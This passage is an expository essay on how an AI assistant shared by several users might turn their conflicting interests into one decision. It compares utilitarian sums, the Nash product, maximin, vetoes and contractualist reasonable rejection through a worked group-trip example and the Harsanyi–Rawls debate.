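# Aggregation or unanimity when an AI serves users with conflicting interests

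## One assistant, several users, one decision

A shared assistant is an AI system that takes instructions from, or acts for, several users at once. It may answer requests in a team's chat channel or control a family's heating. Most requests raise no conflict, because they concern only the person who made them or everyone wants the same thing. But some decisions have a single outcome for the whole group, and an outcome that suits one member can be bad for another. The assistant's designer then has to give it a way to turn several people's interests into one choice.

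One approach is to add up the benefits to everyone and choose the option with the largest total. Another is to look for an option that each person can accept, even if the total is smaller. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), a study of which approach people prefer, says that researchers in decision theory, AI and philosophy have mostly taken the first, often without reflecting on it. Other rules lie in between, and even in a small example, all of these rules can select different options.

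### Four plans for a joint trip

Three colleagues, A, B and C, want to travel together and leave the booking to an assistant they share. It can book one of four plans for all three. If it books none, each travels separately.

| Option | A's gain | B's gain | C's gain | Total | Product | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling separately (fallback) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 90 | 80 | −5 | 165 | – | −5 |
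| Q | 70 | 60 | 10 | 140 | 42,000 | 10 |
| R | 50 | 45 | 30 | 125 | 67,500 | 30 |
| S | 35 | 35 | 35 | 105 | 42,875 | 35 |

A person's *utility* from an option is a number that measures how good the outcome is for them, including price, hours, comfort, company and anything else they care about. The *fallback* is what each person gets if the group ends up with no joint option; bargaining theorists call it the disagreement point. A *gain* is the utility from an option minus the utility from the fallback. If travelling separately is worth 40 to C and plan Q is worth 50, C's gain from Q is 10. The negative number under P means that C would do slightly better travelling separately.

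The table puts all three people on one scale, so a point for A counts as much as a point for C. This requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgment that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's, and not everyone accepts that such judgments make sense. The example also assumes that the colleagues can't pay each other. If they could, A and B might choose P and use some of their large gains to compensate C for the loss.

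An option is *Pareto efficient* when no other option makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. All four plans are efficient, because each step down the table from P to S makes A and B worse off and C better off, so switching between any two plans makes someone worse off. Travelling separately is not efficient, because Q, R and S are each better for all three people. Efficiency therefore rules out this fallback but does not determine which of the four plans to choose.

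The utilitarian sum picks the option with the largest total utility, which is P, with 165. The large gains to A and B outweigh the small loss to C. If the assistant considers only options that leave nobody below the fallback, the same rule selects Q, with 140. Under the same restriction, the Nash product picks the option with the largest product of gains, which is R, with 50 × 45 × 30 = 67,500. Maximin picks the option whose worst-off person gains the most, which is S, where the smallest gain is 35.

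The steps between the plans differ in how much C gains for each point A and B lose. Moving from P to Q takes a combined 40 points from A and B and gives C 15. Moving from Q to R takes another 35 and gives C 20, the highest ratio of gain to loss in the table. Moving from R to S takes 25 more and gives C only 5. Someone who cares about both C's position and the others' losses has some reason to stop at R, though the figures alone don't determine how much weight each concern should have.

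It also matters whether a rule is applied to gains or to utilities. The sum ranks the plans the same way in both cases, because the same three fallback utilities are subtracted from every plan. Maximin can pick a different plan. Suppose that travelling separately is worth 20 each to A and B but 100 to C, who lives next to the station. Plan P then leaves A with a utility of 110, B with 100 and C with 95, while Q leaves B with only 80 and each of the other two plans leaves someone with less than that. Applied to utilities, maximin picks P, which came last when the rule was applied to gains. The example below uses gains.

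### Three meanings of unanimity

People who argue for or against "unanimity" in group decisions may have quite different principles in mind.

The weakest is the *Pareto condition*, under which x ranks above y if everyone prefers x to y. All the rules compared here satisfy it, because raising everyone's gain raises the total, the smallest gain and, where the gains are positive, the product. But the condition applies only where people agree. It ranks Q, R and S above travelling separately but can't rank any of the four plans against another, because C disagrees with A and B on every pair.

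A *veto* is a stricter rule. It requires unanimity, so the assistant may choose an option only if every party prefers it to the fallback. C can block P, but Q, R and S remain, and the group still needs another way to choose among them. The outcome also depends heavily on the fallback. If separate fares go up and travelling alone becomes 10 points worse for C, C's gain from P rises from −5 to 5 and P passes, even though the plan is the same and C likes it no more than before.

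*Reasonable rejection* is a moral standard from contractualism, the family of views on which an act or principle is justified by what the people affected would agree to or could not reasonably reject. The question is whether C has good enough grounds for objecting, given what A and B would lose under the alternatives. The result can differ from that of a veto. C prefers Q to travelling alone and so would not veto it, but might fairly object that Q gives A seven times as much when R was available. Conversely, someone may prefer the fallback and still have only a weak complaint, for example because the loss is trivial and everyone else's need is great. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) uses a related form of the standard, proposing that AI systems be aligned with principles that people with different values could agree on under fair and impartial conditions.

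Both the veto and reasonable rejection are in dispute. A defender of the sum will ask why a loss of 5 to C should prevent gains of 170 to the others, and a defender of the veto can reply that C never agreed to take that loss for them. Agreement on the Pareto condition does not help either side, because it does not rank P against Q. The principle that an option should be chosen if everyone prefers it does not imply that each person may block an option.

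### Assistants made for one user

Developers of language-model assistants have mostly not had to choose among these rules, because they made the assistants for one person at a time. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies and calls this the single-user assumption, under which the assistant's information and authority centre on one primary user.

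The assumption of a single user is built into a model early. A chat template, which formats a conversation for the model, typically has one role for the system's instructions, one for the user and one for the assistant. When users A, B and C all write, the software has to put their messages into the single user role, perhaps with a name in front of each. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in training. Fine-tuning on example answers teaches the model to give one response to the whole context, and training on human preferences usually reduces those preferences to one reward number.

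A model can read the names and work out who wants what. A developer could build its reward from the sum of the users' gains, their product or the smallest gain, so a single reward number isn't inherently utilitarian. But ordinary training for one user doesn't specify any of these rules, and Yang and colleagues suggest that a model without an explicit rule may favour whoever words a request most assertively.

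Meanwhile, companies have begun to put assistants into groups. OpenAI piloted group chats in November 2025 so that friends, family or coworkers could plan and make decisions together with ChatGPT (*Introducing group chats in ChatGPT*, 2025). It began winding the feature down on July 9, 2026, but wrote in *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* that it still wants ChatGPT to become more collaborative.

Workplace products have gone further by putting AI in shared channels. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which places one Claude in a Slack channel, where it works with everyone present and anyone can pick up a conversation where the last person left off. Cat Wu, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company's earlier products were "very single player". In August Slack announced a product that brings coding agents from several companies into shared channels. Nuñez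 (2026) reported in *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* that most work with such agents was still between one person and one agent.

The research is just as recent. Chen and colleagues reviewed 58 studies, 38 of them from 2026, and drew from them 118 cases in which an assistant for one user came to involve other people and this led, or could lead, to harm or failure. Enterprises and other organisations account for 31 of the cases, households for 6, and travel planning and booking for 5. These counts mostly reflect where researchers have looked. The review admitted only studies that described a risk, so its counts can't be used to estimate how often shared assistants run into trouble. The review also includes a household version of the trip problem, in which people give one smart-home assistant different temperature preferences. If they share a room, it can have only one temperature,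 and the fallback is perhaps the thermostat's previous setting.

An assistant that deals with several people does not always serve all of them. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) examines agents that represent one person, the principal, in dealings with a counterparty whose interests may conflict with the principal's. If A had sent such an agent to negotiate with B and C, its job would have been to secure plan P, or something close to it, for A. An assistant shared by A, B and C has all three as principals.

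### Rank, permission and equal standing

Rank or permission settles many conflicts among users, without any need to compare what each user would gain. If a chief executive tells the assistant to halt a project and an engineer tells it to carry on, the assistant should follow the chief executive because of rank. If someone asks for salary records they aren't entitled to see, it should refuse. Chen and colleagues classify failures of this kind, such as following the instruction with less authority behind it, as breakdowns of authority. They list coordination failures separately, including group itineraries that leave out somebody's preferences and assistants that resolve conflicts between preferences inconsistently.

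The large developers have published fairly detailed guidance on whose instructions take priority. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives trust in roughly descending order to Anthropic, operators (the businesses and developers who build on the model) and users. In a genuine conflict, Claude should lean towards the operator, unless that would mean, for example, actively harming the user. OpenAI's "Chain of Command" gives each instruction an authority level, and the model puts the higher level first. Neither ordering can decide between people on the same level, and A, B and C are all users. Access controls don't resolve such conflicts either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) explains that administrators decide which tools and data Claude may use in each channel, after which everyone there can give it tasks, but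 these permissions don't determine which trip Claude should book.

Yang and colleagues put rank and aggregation into one formula. The assistant should take the action *a* that maximises

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + w_N U_N(a),

where Uᵢ is the utility of user *i* and wᵢ is a priority weight that somebody sets from outside. Hard constraints come first: the assistant may not satisfy a junior request at the expense of a conflicting senior one, or reveal information to people without access to it.

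For three colleagues with equal weights and no such constraints, the formula is the utilitarian sum, and it picks P. With the added constraint that nobody may fall below the fallback, it picks Q. Changing the weights can also change the result. With A and B at 1, a weight for C between about 2.2 and 5 leads to R, and a higher one leads to S. So the formula doesn't settle the dispute over which weights and constraints to choose. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and describe their benchmark, Muses-Bench, as a test of whether models comply with explicit policies rather than of how they aggregate preferences in general.

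*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 650 group-travel tasks, is a closer counterpart to the trip example. An agent chats with simulated travellers, each of whom has hidden preferences, and 77.4% of the tasks contain at least one conflict within the group. The agent can ask somebody to compromise. It can also split the group for part of the trip, but it loses points for doing so.

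Cheng et al. score the final itinerary for group utility, which is average satisfaction minus any penalty for splitting, and separately for fairness, which is the lowest individual score divided by the highest. If we treat the gains in the table as individual scores, P has the highest average, while fairness is 100% for S, 60% for R and about 14% for Q. The fairness ratio doesn't measure how well off people are, so a dismal plan worth 10 to each colleague would also score 100%. The benchmark reports utility and fairness separately, so it provides no measure of how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

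None of the nine models that Cheng and colleagues tested reached 55% on fairness. That is weak evidence about how the models treat conflicting interests, because at most 12% of any model's itineraries passed basic feasibility checks, such as workable transport and lodging. The fairness scores therefore mostly describe infeasible trips, and the unevenness may come from poor planning as much as from any tendency to favour some travellers. The models included GPT-5.1, and OpenAI has released several others since. In the wider literature up to September 2026, Chen and colleagues found no mechanism shown to reliably turn several people's preferences into a plan that is both feasible and equitable.

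## Adding up everyone's welfare

Yang and colleagues propose that shared assistants use a weighted sum of the users' utilities, a formula much older than language models. Its best-known defence is a theorem from the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Harsanyi showed that anyone who meets a few conditions on choice under risk has to rank options by such a sum. None of the conditions assumes that utilities should be added, and the only one that connects the chooser to the people affected is a weak form of unanimity.

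### The aggregation theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries, meaning options whose outcome depends on chance. A person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory if their preferences over lotteries meet four conditions. First, the person can compare any two lotteries. Second, if they prefer x to y and y to z, they prefer x to z. Third, if they rank x, y and z in that order, they prefer some mixture of x and z to y, and prefer y to some other mixture of x and z. Fourth, adding the same chance of a third lottery to both x and y doesn't change which of the two they prefer (*independence*). Such a person's preferences can be represented by a utility scale on which a lottery's utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

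For example, let C's worst plan, P, count as 0 and C's best, S, as 1. If C doesn't mind whether the assistant books R for certain or runs a lottery with an 87.5% chance of S and a 12.5% chance of P, then R has a utility of 0.875 for C. C's gains in the trip table have the same spacing, since R's 30 is seven-eighths of the way from P's −5 to S's 35.

Now add a chooser, who ranks lotteries on the group's behalf. Suppose that each member of the group satisfies the axioms, that the chooser does too, and that the chooser is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Then there are weights w₁ to w_N and a constant k such that the chooser's utility is

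W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + w_N U_N + k.

The constant doesn't affect any choice. With only the indifference condition, a weight can be zero or negative. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) keeps this weak condition so that a chooser can count a sociopath's pleasure against an option. If the chooser must also prefer whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody, every weight is positive. The theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes, and it fails when their beliefs differ.

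*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) gives a proof for two people that needs very little mathematics. The two people, A and C, each have a utility scale that runs from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. If each person gets the same utility from two outcomes, both people are indifferent between them, and so is the chooser. The chooser's utility therefore depends only on theirs. W(a, c) is the chooser's utility when A's is a and C's is c, with W(0, 0) set to 0.

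The main step compares two ways of using a coin. In a *joint toss*, heads gives A a utility of a and C a utility of c, and tails gives both of them 0. In a *split toss*, heads gives A a utility of a and C 0, while tails gives C a utility of c and A 0. In either toss A has an even chance of a or 0, so A is indifferent between the tosses. C is indifferent for the same reason. The chooser must then be indifferent too, which gives

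½W(a, c) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, c),

and therefore W(a, c) = W(a, 0) + W(0, c). The chooser's utility splits into a part for A and a part for C.

To find A's part, recall what it means for A's utility to be a. A is indifferent between that outcome and a lottery with probability a of A's best outcome and otherwise A's worst. If C gets 0 throughout, C is indifferent as well, so the chooser is too, and W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0). In the same way W(0, c) = c × W(0, 1). If we call W(1, 0) A's weight and W(0, 1) C's weight, the result is

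W(a, c) = w_A a + w_C c.

Repeating the steps adds a term for B. The proof assumes there are outcomes in which one person gets something and the other gets 0, whether or not anyone could bring them about. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that Harsanyi made this assumption explicit only in 1992, and that other proofs don't need it but may allow more than one set of weights.

When applied only to the plans, the Pareto condition could not rank P against Q. Extended to lotteries and combined with expected utility theory, it leads to a rule that settles every such disagreement. The condition is therefore stronger than it looks, and some critics reject it. If a and c are both 1, the joint toss leaves A and C equally well off however the coin falls, while the split toss always leaves one of them with everything and the other with nothing. Someone who values equality for its own sake will prefer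 the joint toss, even though A and C are both indifferent. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, counts this as a principled reason to reject the condition. Since neither A nor C prefers the joint toss, a defender of the sum can ask for whose sake the chooser prefers it.

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a chooser who nearly satisfies the condition must still follow a rule close to a weighted sum.

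### Where the weights come from

The theorem guarantees that weights exist but doesn't determine them. This matters because a utility scale has no natural unit. Multiplying all of C's utilities by 4 changes none of C's preferences or choices, over lotteries as well as plans. But the unweighted sum now picks R, with 50 + 45 + 120 = 215, instead of P, which falls to 150. The chooser could undo the change by dividing C's weight by 4, so choosing the weights is equivalent to choosing the units. C's choices can't determine C's weight or unit, because they only compare C's outcomes with one another.

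One solution is to give everyone a scale of the same length. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive such a rule from axioms. They keep expected utility and a strong form of the Pareto condition, and add anonymity, which means that swapping people's preferences around can't change the group's ranking. They also limit how far other options may influence the ranking of any two. The only rule that meets these conditions scores each person's worst option 0 and best option 1, then adds up everyone's scores for each option.

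| Option | Sum of gains | C's gains × 4 | Ranges 0 to 1, with fallback | Ranges 0 to 1, four plans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 165 | 150 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Q | 140 | 170 | 1.90 | 1.57 |
| R | 125 | 215 | 1.99 | 1.37 |
| S | 105 | 210 | 1.83 | 1.00 |

When the fallback counts as one of the options, P beats R by only 2.00 to 1.99. A's gains span 90 points and C's only 40, so after rescaling, a point for C counts more than twice as much as a point for A. Without the fallback, the ranges for A and B shrink and R drops to 1.37. Adding a plan that nobody would choose over travelling separately can even change the winner. Suppose the assistant finds a fifth plan that leaves A 10 points worse off and doesn't affect B or C. A's range stretches to 100 points, and R now beats P by 2.04 to 2.00.

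Peitler and Schlag think some dependence on context is reasonable, and offer two versions of the rule. One takes each person's range over the options currently available. The other takes it over everything that could be available in that setting, so adding a plan that was already possible doesn't change the scale. They support the wider range with an example from Pearce (2021). Under option x, four children each get 1,001 toys and a fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five prefer x, but if every child's scale includes the possibility of dying, one more toy is a tiny fraction of that scale and the rule chooses y. For a travel assistant, someone would have to decide how bad the worst trip on the scale should be.

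Equal ranges are hard to defend as a measure of welfare. If A cares a lot which plan wins and C hardly cares, rescaling hides the difference. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) agreed with the philosopher John Rawls that the method needs arbitrary and implausible moral assumptions. His own method was to imagine being in another person's circumstances with that person's tastes. He thought this made sense because the same basic psychological laws govern everyone's preferences, so with C's biology and life history, you would have C's utility function. He conceded that we often know too little about people to do this accurately. But we do it constantly, for example when we decide which friend would get more out of a present. A shared assistant would have to make the same judgments, often from little more than a few messages.

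### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi used the same exercise in a separate argument for adding up welfare. An observer imagines having an equal chance of being A, B or C, with that person's circumstances and tastes. Plan P then has an expected utility of (90 + 80 − 5) / 3 = 55, compared with about 47 for Q, 42 for R and 35 for S. An observer who maximises expected utility picks the plan with the highest average utility, and in a group of fixed size that plan also has the highest total.

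*Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (Harsanyi, 1977) describes a moral judgment as a preference someone would hold if they had an equal chance of occupying every position in society. A millionaire who favours capitalism because of the money is expressing a personal preference. The preference is moral if the millionaire would still favour capitalism under that condition.

Rawls started from a similar idea and reached a different conclusion. In his *original position*, people choose principles for their society's basic institutions without knowing their own social position, talents or interests. Rawls thought they could not use probabilities either, because they would have no evidence that the positions were equally likely and would find it hard to justify a gamble on that assumption to their descendants. He argued that they would instead follow maximin and guard against the worst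 position. Rawls was writing about institutions, but applying his reasoning to the trip leads to S.

Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid probabilities, because a person who always prepares for the worst acts as if the worst were almost certain. He imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Under maximin, the New Yorker must turn down the Chicago job because the plane could crash, however unlikely that is. In his medical example, two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for one. Under maximin, the drug goes to a patient with terminal cancer, who would live a few months longer, instead of an otherwise healthy patient who would recover.

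Rawls defended this priority for the worst-off with Kant's principle that we must not treat people merely as means. Harsanyi thought that refusing to meet one person's urgent need for the sake of another's trivial one could equally count as treating the first person as a means.

Harsanyi and Rawls also disagreed about risk. In Harsanyi's view, the observer needs no extra caution, because people's utilities already reflect their attitudes to risk. Rawls objected that whether people like or dislike gambling has no moral significance and shouldn't affect what is just.

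Giving up probabilities need not lead to maximin. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four rules for choosing without them, which don't all give the same plan for the trip. Treating the positions as equally likely gives P, and maximin gives S. Minimax regret minimizes the largest amount anyone could lose compared with their best plan. It gives Q, where the largest loss is 25, against 40 for P and R and 55 for S. Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of the best and worst positions and gives S, R or P, depending on the weight given to the best.

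Harsanyi's examples are good evidence against maximin but weaker evidence for adding up welfare, because a rule that gave moderate extra weight to the worst-off could also give the antibiotic to the patient it would cure. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the disagreement comes from different moral ideals, not simply from a mistake in decision theory. Rawls wanted to represent autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality, while Harsanyi wanted an impersonal point of view. Experiments on what people choose behind a veil of ignorance can't determine which of these ideals the veil should express.

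### Do the utilities measure welfare?

Harsanyi took the sum of utilities in his theorems to be a sum of welfare. The economist Amartya Sen objected that these utilities represent choices between lotteries and need not measure how well off anybody is. He wrote that the theorem gives "only linearity". Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, distinguish this from John Weymark's related point that even the linearity has no significance, because it depends on an optional way of writing preferences down. We could replace each person's utility function with any other that ranks the lotteries in the same order, but the chooser's function would then usually not be a plain sum.

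Sen's objection can change which plan wins. Suppose the gains in the trip table measure welfare, and all three colleagues are cautious enough to be indifferent between a certain gain of 20 and an even chance of 10 or 40. Each person's utility can then be the logarithm of their welfare gain, since each doubling of the gain adds the same utility. Adding these utilities ranks plans by the product of the gains. Among the plans that make everyone better off, the chooser picks R even though Q has more total welfare, so this chooser can satisfy every condition of the theorem without being a utilitarian.

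According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, the theorem leads to utilitarianism if people should be neutral about risks to their own welfare, and to prioritarianism if they should be averse to such risks. Prioritarianism gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. A utilitarian could complete the argument by defending neutrality, but neutrality implausibly implies that a fair double-or-nothing bet on one's entire welfare is as good as keeping what one has.

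Harsanyi held that these utilities measure something morally important. He inferred that if someone pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, the $1,000 matters at least a thousand times as much to them as the $5. Sen disputed the assumption behind this inference, that a person's willingness to gamble shows how large a benefit is to them and not just their attitude to risk.

Greaves argues instead that words such as "welfare" had no exact scale before decision theory. People could say that one life was better than another, but not precisely how much better. Similarly, "twice the size" is unclear for a box unless you specify height or volume. Lotteries supply one sensible scale, and there was no earlier one for Harsanyi to get wrong. This may answer the charge that he confused two quantities, but it does less to support plan P. If several scales are acceptable, a critic can choose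 one on which the theorem's sum is not a sum of welfare.

Fleurbaey and Mongin reply formally, starting with a utilitarian who ranks risk-free outcomes by total welfare, measured independently of any lottery. They assume this person can extend the ranking to lotteries and still meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem then implies that a sum of lottery-based utilities gives the same ranking. If people's welfare can vary in enough different ways, the two sums can rank every outcome the same way only if the utilities match welfare apart from the choice of unit and zero. The logarithms above fail this test because they rank R above Q, while total welfare ranks Q above R. Any other chooser who meets the conditions must therefore use a weighted sum of welfare, though not necessarily with equal weights. Prioritarians can still reject the starting assumption, and Fleurbaey and Mongin present the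 result as an answer to Sen, not as a proof of utilitarianism.

The gap between choice and welfare is also a practical problem for an assistant that learns utilities from behaviour. *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning preferences, describes a smart pantry whose user eats Doritos whenever they are available. The system infers that the user prefers them, but the user may want to eat better and be giving in to habit. An assistant that added up utilities inferred this way could maximise the total and still serve its users badly.

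### A coin toss between equal claims

Suppose the assistant has one free upgrade, which A and B want equally and can't share. Total welfare is the same whoever gets it, so adding up welfare ranks tossing a coin and simply giving the upgrade to A equally. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is better, because it gives B a chance. Accepting his view means giving up the independence axiom for the assistant's choices, though A and B may still follow it in their own.

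In 1977, Harsanyi gave a general answer to objections of this kind. He argued that when we make moral choices for a whole society, we should be at least as rational as when we look after our own interests.

Diamond's view faces a consistency problem. Suppose the chooser tosses the coin and A wins. The chooser can now give A the upgrade or toss again, and if tossing was strictly better the first time, Diamond's supporters must explain why it isn't better now. One explanation is that B has already had a fair chance. But then the value of an outcome depends on how it came about, and a utilitarian can use the same idea. If B minds being passed over more than losing a toss, tossing produces the higher total welfare. This reply fails if B would never find out about being passed over, and Diamond's supporters can say that B deserves a chance even then.

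If an upgrade is worth the same to A and B, maximizing total welfare permits the assistant to toss a coin. If it is worth 51 to A and 50 to B, the rule requires the assistant to give it to A every time the same case comes up.

### Many decisions for the same people

A shared assistant usually makes many decisions for the same users, which gives a more practical reason to maximise the sum. Suppose the three colleagues take three trips with the same four kinds of plan, and each of them is in C's, A's and B's position once. If the assistant always picks P, everyone gains 90 + 80 − 5 = 165 over the three trips. Always picking R gives each of them 125, and always picking S gives 105. All three do best when the assistant maximises the sum, even though each of them loses once. The arithmetic is the same as for Harsanyi's observer, with turns instead of chances, but nobody has to imagine being someone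 else, because each person can support the rule by adding up only their own gains.

This works only if different people lose on different trips. Suppose C is in the losing position on a share p of the trips and takes the other two positions equally often on the rest. C's average gain from plan P is then 85 − 90p, which exceeds the 35 from plan S only if p is below 5/9, or about 56%. Always choosing R becomes better for C than always choosing P once p exceeds about 52%.

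A lasting difference in tastes can easily push p higher. If A and B like mountains and C likes cities, C may lose every time. Over three trips, A then gains 270, B gains 240 and C loses 15. The total is 495, the same as when the colleagues took turns, so the two histories rank equally by total welfare.

Luck also matters when there are few decisions. If chance determines who is in the losing position on each trip, there is a 78% probability that somebody is in it at least twice over three trips, and that person does worse than they would have under S. Over 30 trips, the probability that anyone does worse than under S falls to about 2%. The argument is therefore strongest for a long series of small decisions among people whose tastes vary, and it gives a user who is regularly outvoted no reason to accept the rule.

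The assistant could give such a user more weight after each loss, or let users trade concessions across decisions, but then it would sometimes reject the plan with the largest total welfare. A utilitarian might still recommend this if C would otherwise stop using the assistant and the others would lose the benefit of travelling together. That reason is weaker when C can't leave, for example because an employer chose the assistant for the whole team.

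## Requiring an outcome that each user can accept

Maximising total welfare offers C little if C keeps losing and can't leave. A veto protects C most directly, because C can block plan P however much A and B would gain from it. A milder protection lets C object, but the AI then weighs the objection against what A and B would lose to decide whether it is reasonable. Economists developed the case for the veto while thinking about taxes and constitutions, and the test of whether an objection is reasonable comes from moral philosophy.

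### The case for a veto

In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that parliaments approve public spending by unanimous vote, in an essay later translated as *A New Principle of Just Taxation* (1958). According to *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* (2006), he reasoned that people would then pay only for things they valued at least as much as their share of the cost. Each person votes on what the spending is worth to them, so nobody has to compare values between people. Likewise, an assistant that gives each user a veto needs only a yes or no from each of them about each plan, without knowing whether a point for A matters as much as a point for C.

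Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, asked how many members of a group should have to agree before the group acts. They answered from the point of view of one member, who can lose in two ways. Losses from being overruled fall as more people have to agree, and they reach zero under unanimity because nobody willingly consents to a loss. The time and effort lost in reaching a decision rise as more people have to agree, especially steeply near unanimity. A group that needs only some of its members can turn to someone else when one of them asks for too much, but if it needs all of them, each can hold out for most of the benefit. The best rule for the member minimizes the sum of the two losses.

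Suppose one of the three colleagues expects these costs, in points per decision:

| People who must agree | Cost of being overruled | Cost of reaching a decision | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Any two | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| All three | 0 | 10 | 10 |

This colleague would want two out of three to agree. If the decisions mattered four times as much, the losses from being overruled would be 48, 20 and 0, and unanimity would have the lowest sum. Buchanan and Tullock similarly expected people to insist on near-unanimity where the group could take away their property, and to accept weaker rules for most ordinary public business.

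An assistant could make decisions easier to reach by asking everyone at once and suggesting compromises. If this cut the effort of reaching unanimous agreement from 10 to 4, unanimity would be best even for the smaller decisions. The assistant could save still more effort by not asking anyone. Buchanan and Tullock point out in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the same book, that handing every decision to one person eliminates bargaining but leaves everyone else exposed to choices they disagree with.

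People can also agree unanimously to a rule that doesn't require unanimity. *The Rule of Unanimity*, the chapter between those two, describes a person who doesn't know which side they will be on in future decisions. That person may accept majority rule because the time it saves outweighs the occasional loss, and everyone else may accept it for the same reason. Viktor Vanberg (2026) explains in *Political Economy with a Normative Purpose* that Buchanan thought majority rule was legitimate only with this kind of prior agreement. Similarly, the three colleagues could all authorise the assistant to maximise the sum. If C refuses because C expects to lose every time, the group again needs everyone's consent for each trip.

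### Where the veto fails

A veto only rules out options. Once C has blocked P, the assistant still needs the sum, the product or some other rule to choose among Q, R and S. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) separates the two steps in a similar way. It describes a contract as an agreement that leaves each party better off, in expectation, than its best outside option, and uses the Nash product to measure how good an agreement is.

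Sometimes no plan is acceptable to every user. If Q, R and S are sold out, C's veto means that everyone goes separately, and A and B give up 170 points to spare C a loss of 5. This outcome is more likely in larger groups. Suppose each user independently has a 5% chance of finding a given plan worse than the fallback. The plan then has an 86% chance of passing in a group of three, 60% in a group of ten and only 8% in a group of fifty. A veto rule that works for three colleagues would therefore block most plans in a busy company channel. These figures also assume that users answer honestly, but a user who would be content with Q might threaten to veto it in the hope of getting S.

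The veto also protects whoever the fallback favours. Suppose the assistant rebooks last year's trip unless everyone agrees to a change, and last year's trip was P. A and B will block Q, R, S and separate travel, because each is worse for them than P. C must then accept P, even though the veto protected C from it under the earlier fallback. All four plans are Pareto efficient, so whichever is the default will stay in place. Similarly, if a shared room's thermostat stays at its previous setting until all six occupants agree to change it, one person who likes 24 degrees can keep it there against the other five.

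Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, gives a starker example. If nobody may take anything from him without his consent, he can keep his twenty-seventh fur coat even when it could pay to feed someone else's sick child. Rae also argues that politics can't free people from other people's authority, because a government that does nothing has also made a choice. Leaving the temperature at 24 degrees is likewise a choice, and the five people in the hot room never consented to it.

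Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, consider two versions of this criticism. One is that unanimity treats options unequally, because the status quo needs fewer supporters than any alternative. The other is that it treats people unequally, because those who like the status quo have more power. Munger and Vanberg call the challenge serious, but they reply that anyone who wants to override a veto needs another way to tell which changes are legitimate, and that it is hard to find one that doesn't depend on people's agreement. This reply has some force, but it doesn't help an assistant's designer much, because the designer must choose a default before anyone can veto a departure from it. Wicksell himself held that taxation by consent gives just results only if the distribution of property is already just.

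### Combining several decisions

A veto can be less restrictive if it applies to several decisions together. Suppose the colleagues also have to choose a venue for next month's meeting. Compared with the usual venue, one near C's home would give C 45 more points and A and B 10 fewer each. If the decisions were separate, C would veto plan P, and A and B would veto the new venue. But together the two give A 80 points, B 70 and C 40, which is better for all three than the fallback, or than Q, R or S with the usual venue.

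*The Rule of Unanimity* argues that a decision can win everyone's consent without directly benefiting everyone, if those who gain compensate those who lose. Buchanan and Tullock mostly had payments in mind, but people who can't or won't pay each other can offer concessions on other decisions instead.

The new venue would also make the other plans more attractive to C. With Q, it gives A 60, B 50 and C 55, and with R, it gives them 40, 35 and 75. No user would veto any of the three packages, so the assistant still has to choose among them. The package with P has the largest total, but C would prefer either of the others.

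The arrangement also requires trust. Once the trip is over, A and B would do better by vetoing the venue. The colleagues therefore have to give up their separate vetoes when they accept the package, and the assistant has to carry out both parts. If C thinks the second part will happen with probability *p*, the package is worth 45*p* − 5 to C. C might still prefer the package to travelling separately despite serious doubts about the promise (*p* need only be above 1/9), but would need to be nearly certain of it to give up plan S (*p* above 8/9).

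### Which objections are reasonable

C can use a veto whether or not C's reasons are good. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a test that depends on people's reasons. On his account, an act is wrong if it violates principles for general conduct that nobody could reasonably reject. Unlike the people in Rawls's original position, the people in Scanlon's account know who they are and what they stand to lose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, these people consider each other's interests because they want to be able to justify their conduct to one another.

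Each person may object to a principle only on their own behalf. We compare these objections one by one, so several weaker ones can't together outweigh a stronger one. If a principle burdens one person, but every alternative would burden someone else more, the first person can't reasonably reject it.

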